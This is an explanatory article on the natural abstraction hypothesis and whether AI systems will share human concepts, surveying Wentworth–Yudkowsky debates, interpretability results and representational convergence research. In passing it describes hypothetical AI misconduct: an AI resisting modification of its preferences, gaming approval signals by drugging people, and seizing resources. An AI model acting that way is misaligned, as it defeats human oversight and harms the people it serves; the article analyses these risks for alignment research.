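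Max Harms, who also works on corrigibility, objected that the chefs already share a goal. He argued that agents who know they want the same thing will coordinate and make their actions easy to follow, so the restaurant example doesn't show how an AI would treat people whose goals differ from its own. He predicted that the proposed agent would be relatively easy to build and would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since those are useful for almost any goal.

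Wentworth replied that this misses the role of the constraints. He hopes many different terminal goals will have subgoals with roughly the same constraints, and an agent that respected them would build batteries only in ways that left other plans intact. A follow-up comment conceded that there might be some hope if such a natural set of constraints exists, and compared it to limiting an agent to local, reversible changes.

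That defence works best for things with many uses. A wide range of goals would imply a constraint against destroying metal ores or power plants, but it is less clear that they would imply one against destroying humans, because most conceivable goals don't require humans. The proposal works only if humans are among the agents whose plans the AI respects, and Wentworth and Lorell don't prove that they would be.

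Corrigibility could also be a natural concept without being a natural disposition. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* explains that alignment researchers considered corrigibility desirable but unnatural because a rational agent should want to keep its current preferences, so it will resist having people modify them. An AI could understand corrigibility perfectly and still resist for that reason. An agent without terminal goals might not have the same motive, which is part of the appeal of Wentworth and Lorell's idea. They proposed experiments in training such an agent but reported no results. Yudkowsky had not replied to Wentworth's second answer in the thread by June 2026.

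### Did Wentworth misread Yudkowsky?

Several people in the thread thought Wentworth had misidentified which part of the AI would be alien. One commenter divided a mind into its world model and everything else, including planning and motivations. On the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI mainly claim that everything else will be alien. An AI might have no emotions or motivations in our sense, but instead have components that divide up the same jobs in ways with no human analogue. Researchers might find the AI's concept of human flourishing and still be unable to tell whether the AI was planning to bring flourishing about or just reorganizing its knowledge.

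On this reading, the MIRI view is compatible with natural abstraction. The same commenter estimated that MIRI people would put the probability of doom at 90% or more even if the hypothesis is true, because they don't expect anyone to finish the necessary research before AI companies build something lethal by trial and error. Yudkowsky did not give a figure in his reply.

Another commenter recalled the title of a 2013 post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", and doubted that Yudkowsky would ever say that a superintelligence doesn't know what people want. A former MIRI researcher remembered worrying more than Yudkowsky did about identifying concepts inside an AI. Yudkowsky had expected AI developers to solve much of the problem along the way, because a concept such as carbon atoms in a diamond is stable. The researcher wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky still thought so. Someone else replied that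 Yudkowsky might be optimistic about explaining carbon atoms to an AI but not about explaining kindness toward humans.

A commenter also went through Wentworth's doom story step by step and said Yudkowsky would reject much of it, because Yudkowsky thinks a smart AI would understand human values and the difficulty is making it care about them. The commenter later told readers to ignore this criticism and linked to another comment in the thread.

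The misreading charge is at least half right. Yudkowsky's reply contradicts the extreme premise that no human concept translates, and he guessed that pointing was the larger issue. But he still expected an AI to lack some reflective concepts entirely, and he named corrigibility and human values as the places where "unnatural abstractions" concern him. Wentworth's original claim, which was limited to the concepts "in the places which matter", fits Yudkowsky's reply better than Wentworth's simplified story does.

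His position may also have softened. In 2022 he called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale", while in 2024 he expected noticeable overlap between AI and human concepts for parts of the natural world. The commenter who noticed the contrast was careful about it, because Yudkowsky had never been particularly happy with *AGI Ruin*, a self-described rant, and a reply in a conversation is naturally more modest. Yudkowsky also didn't say that he had changed his mind. The two statements could also both be true, if the 2022 passage was about how an AI thinks and the 2024 reply was about what it has concepts of.

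### Alien preferences in the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares focus on what an AI will want. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains, developers can't directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they have to train it on external signs, such as whether people express approval. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. Or training might produce some strange internal preference, and the thing that best satisfies it could be as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. The Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, calls such preferences "alien drives" and describes AIs as "grown" rather than "crafted".

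This argument doesn't require the AI to lack human concepts. An AI that drugs people to make them look happy has a usable concept of looking happy, and it may also know that they would object. Yudkowsky and Soares also think alien minds can have value. In the book's online supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities* describes love for strange minds as not so different from love for friends and neighbours. But they fear that an AI's preferences will lead to a future with nothing in it worth caring about.

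In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the company Mechanize objected that no observation could count against this kind of argument. One reader replied that it is a mistake to insist on empirical evidence alone. The reply has some merit, since nobody can observe a superintelligence in advance, but an argument about what training produces should still have implications for current systems.

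Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that an AI that acquires human-like concepts early is more likely to end up with human-like motives, because training can build motives out of the concepts already there. A commenter on Wentworth's post had noticed the same order in current AIs, which seem to learn to represent the world before developers turn them into agents. Carlsmith's argument gives natural abstraction a role in the pointing problem that Wentworth's first answer didn't. Having human-like concepts early only changes the odds, however, since "what the raters like" is as human a concept as "what people value", and training could build a motive out of either.

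Carlsmith also questions how human-like an AI must be to be safe. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that the most important motives are those that lead an AI to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour. These motives apply to actions, so the AI need not care about the same long-term outcomes as people do. The concepts behind its refusal need not be especially human either, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the AI actually meets. Carlsmith admits that this doesn't answer all the standard concerns. An AI that refuses on the basis of alien concepts must still do so on inputs unlike its training data, but this requires getting less right than giving it a goal that describes everything people value.

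## What does the evidence from AI systems show so far?

Shortly before Wentworth published his post in June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to extract readable concepts from their models Claude Sonnet and GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature and try to name the concept it represents.

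One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* called the results "pretty conclusive evidence" for Wentworth, because most of the features were obvious natural abstractions to a human. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge was related to Alcatraz, San Francisco, bridges and tourist destinations. The commenter added that an AI could have many extra concepts without harm, as long as human concepts could be described fairly briefly in its terms.

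Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's paper, replied that people were heavily overrating how explainable the features were. Gao's team had found a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, that tracked "don't stop" and "won't stop". It had seemed to respond to the word "stop" in general, but most instances of the word did not activate it. EleutherAI, a research group, uses the same case to show that an explanation should cover most of the text that activates a feature and exclude the text that doesn't. Here, "stop" covers the activating text but also includes many uses of the word that don't activate the neuron.

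Gao also warned that many features look clean in their strongest activations but messy in weaker ones. Others activate on certain words in financial news, for example, and nobody can explain why they activate on those words and not the neighbouring ones. Another reply pointed out that the autoencoders miss a lot. When the reconstruction from GPT-4's 16 million features replaces the model's real activity, the model predicts text only as well as one trained with about 10% of the compute. This doesn't mean that 90% of the concepts are missing, since a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still be fairly good. But the missing part could be more features like those already found, or something much stranger.

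Later work supports Gao's caution. In tests of autoencoders with up to a million features, many features that looked interpretable failed to activate on new text that matched their descriptions, and wider autoencoders did worse on average. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the results against. The interpretable features are therefore some evidence that language models share human concepts, but they can't show what fraction of a model's concepts are human.

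### The problem with human text

Better autoencoders would still leave a confound, because language models learn from human writing. A model trained to predict that writing would be expected to learn the concepts people use. Even the commenter who found the evidence nearly conclusive said it wasn't surprising, since the models "were distilled from humans". Yudkowsky could accept all of these features and still expect a differently trained or much more capable AI to use different concepts.

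Training on images avoids the problem only partly. People decide what to photograph, usually at human scale and from human viewpoints, so two vision models may resemble each other because their training images reflect the same human choices.

### Do different models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which is that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when their training data, objectives and types of input differ.

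A common test compares a vision model with a language model, using about a thousand captioned images. For each image, researchers find the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly. They then find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to the image's caption, and count how many of those captions belong to the ten images. With unrelated models, about 1% would match by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the share of matches grew as the models became more capable.

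Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two biases that made some of the other evidence for convergence look stronger than it was. Representations with more dimensions can look alike by chance when there are too few examples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well. To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the procedure, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

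They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. A measure of similarity across the whole representation had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for the neighbour test stayed near 0.85. The more capable the language model, the more closely its representation matched the vision model's on which things are alike, but not on how far apart they are, like two maps that show the same neighbouring towns at different distances.

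*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction can itself hide convergence. The best match that chance produces also depends on how many dimensions a model effectively uses, so the correction can penalize larger models too heavily. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). The trend stayed upward when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match. They conclude that whether models converge across the whole representation is still an open question.

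The overlap in the neighbour test falls sharply on much larger sets of images. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the test becoming stricter as the set grows. Among a thousand photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photo may be other dogs, but among a million they may all show the same breed in the same pose, so matching them requires much finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set, the overlap stays nearly stable in several of their tests.

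*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to separate shared relationships from shared distances at both local and global scales. Its global measure links all the items into a tree using the shortest possible connections, then counts the links that two models share. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

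*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Shared categories would produce roughly this kind of agreement about neighbours, which favours Wentworth. But a faithful and robust translation also needs the boundaries of those categories to match in unfamiliar cases, and these tests don't measure that. The language models in the study by Gröger and colleagues were also far weaker than those of late 2026, so the trend is weak evidence about what happens beyond human ability.

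### Models that did not learn from human writing

Scientific models offer a better test for physical concepts. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them not trained on human prose. Some took in molecules as strings of symbols, others took in the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others worked with proteins. Models with very different inputs represented the same small molecules in similar ways. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. Ordinary language models, given the same strings as the chemistry models, also formed similar representations.

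This fits both men's expectations. The evidence also reflects some human influence, because people chose the structures and much of the training data comes from simulations based on human physics. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data shaped the representations more than network design did.

Their results on unfamiliar inputs are less encouraging for Wentworth. When models trained mostly on materials were given molecules very unlike their training data, nearly all produced similar representations that contained little information. By some global measures, the models agreed more than they had on familiar inputs, because they were all missing the same details. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to show that they have found a natural abstraction.

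AlphaZero shows what can happen beyond human level, though only in a board game. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were absent from human play. The study kept only concepts that could be taught to another AI, then showed four of the world's top grandmasters positions that illustrated them, along with some of the moves AlphaZero had considered. All four performed better after the lessons.

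So a superhuman system had formed useful concepts that people lacked, and experts could learn some of them in a limited time. This is evidence against the idea that concepts from outside human culture must be impossible for people to understand. But the researchers had filtered out concepts they couldn't teach, so the result can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, and contains nothing like kindness or consent.

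### Do shared concepts run out where values begin?

Yudkowsky expects human and AI concepts to overlap less as they move from predicting nature towards reflection. The closest available evidence concerns concrete and abstract words. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares how people and models judge the similarity of word meanings. It finds that alignment is "critically driven by concreteness", meaning how closely a word relates to sensory experience.

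This doesn't show that models share our concept of a table better than our concept of justice, though it could easily look like support for Yudkowsky. People and models can agree simply because both put "justice" nearer to "love" than to "table". Two minds could agree in this coarse way while disagreeing about nearly every case of injustice.

People also differ more from each other on abstract concepts than on concrete ones. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites studies that found this in the definitions people give and in their everyday language. In brain scans, people's responses differ more in areas that handle abstract and social thinking than in areas that handle physical objects. So if an AI matches the average person less well on "fairness" than on "chair", human disagreement may explain part of the gap. A fair test would compare how much the AI differs from people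 with how much people differ from each other.

Abstract concepts also aren't necessarily reflective. "Prime number" is abstract but doesn't depend on the thinker's internals, while "painful" is closely tied to sensation and does depend on them. None of these studies directly tests the gradient that Yudkowsky described.

### Which observations would separate the two views?

Both men expect AI models to have concepts such as electrons and trees, so finding more of these won't settle their disagreement. A more informative experiment would be to train a capable model on raw video of people, with no human writing, and look for representations of what people want or find easy to understand. If Wentworth is right, many such concepts should appear in compact form, because they help predict behaviour. If Yudkowsky is right, the model's concepts should match human ones steadily less well from physical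 objects to affordances to values.

Researchers could also track whether successive models keep sharing the same concepts with us as the models become more capable than humans. Continued overlap would support Wentworth, while declining overlap would support the commenter who expects better predictors to discard human concepts.

A third experiment would test whether translations are robust. Researchers could match a model's internal concept to a human one on ordinary examples, then search for the inputs that score highest on the model's version. If people still recognize those inputs as good examples, the translation holds under some optimization. If they don't, either the concepts differ or the researchers measured the model's concept badly, and the trouble with autoencoders shows that it can be hard to tell which.

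Commenters on Wentworth's post also discussed changing the world the AI learns from. One suggested that abstractions are natural mainly because physics is local, which means things directly affect only what is near them in space and time. Another suggested this could be tested by training models in simulated worlds with many more dimensions to see whether they form different abstractions. A third thought conservation laws would matter too. In a simulated world where a moving pattern can vanish without trace, distant places may hold no reliable record of it.

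### Criticism of the hypothesis and its mathematics

One commenter was unsure what it would mean for the natural abstraction hypothesis to be true or false. The hypothesis is about "most" concepts and "most" capable minds, and there is no agreed way to count either. Another commenter thought it held for carbon atoms arranged as a diamond but not for "human", because people mean different things by the word and will disagree more once technology can produce variations on humans. The natural concept might instead be "thinking being", with humans as one case.

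The mathematics is meant to make the claim more precise. In their 2023 review of Wentworth's work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theorems covered only infinite limits and did not explain how a mind encodes an abstraction. The definitions also depended on how one divides the world into variables. Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, there had been no major experiments.

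Wentworth agreed about the infinite limits and the encoding. He thought the right way to divide a system into variables came from physics, since it makes little sense to mix the states of five distant patches of space. One reviewer doubted this, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass, which mixes the positions of all of them. Wentworth said he had run simple checks on small image networks and was trying to find the right answers quickly, not to build a defensible proof. He also admitted he had been overexcited about one of his theoretical claims.

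Nate Soares had hoped to develop a similar theory at MIRI and questioned Wentworth at length during a journey of about 36 hours. He found that one of the main theorems worked only for infinitely many variables, so it could not explain a concept like "window", since there are only finitely many windows. Another assumed that a small summary of the evidence exists, which Soares thought was the main thing to explain. Wentworth conceded that this was "a great big gap".

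Soares expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a vast number of other abstractions. A mind's choice among them would then depend heavily on its design, training and goals. This is a serious problem for Wentworth, because a concept could be natural in his sense and an AI might still not use it.

The 2025 theorem on natural latents applies to finite systems and gives explicit error bounds, so it answers the objection about infinity. But it describes what follows when natural latents exist, and doesn't establish how often they exist in the world or whether an AI will divide the world in the way needed to find them.

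In his end-of-2025 update to *The Plan*, John Wentworth divides the remaining problems into ones about the world and ones about minds. About the world, he still wants to know how to derive high-level laws, such as the gas laws, from low-level physics, and how to fill in realistic detail from a summary. He also wants to explain why so many technical descriptions, from circuits to software, take the form of boxes joined by lines.

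One commenter suggested that those diagrams reflect the limits of human minds. People can't keep track of many interacting causes, so to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, they run a simulation and diagram its code rather than the causes themselves. If the commenter is right, an AI that could follow far more causes at once might have less use for our diagrams. Another reader replied that a textbook could probably explain the freezing point roughly, using rules of thumb and comparisons with other molecules.

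Wentworth considers the mind side of the question much more open. He wants to train different networks on images or video of physical systems and find general rules for how they represent what they learn. He suggests building on singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. A commenter objected that the basic theory describes an ideal learner that considers every solution, while real training improves a network in small steps. If an abstraction needs a thousand parts and is useless until all of them are in place, ordinary training will almost never find it, even if it fits the world very well.
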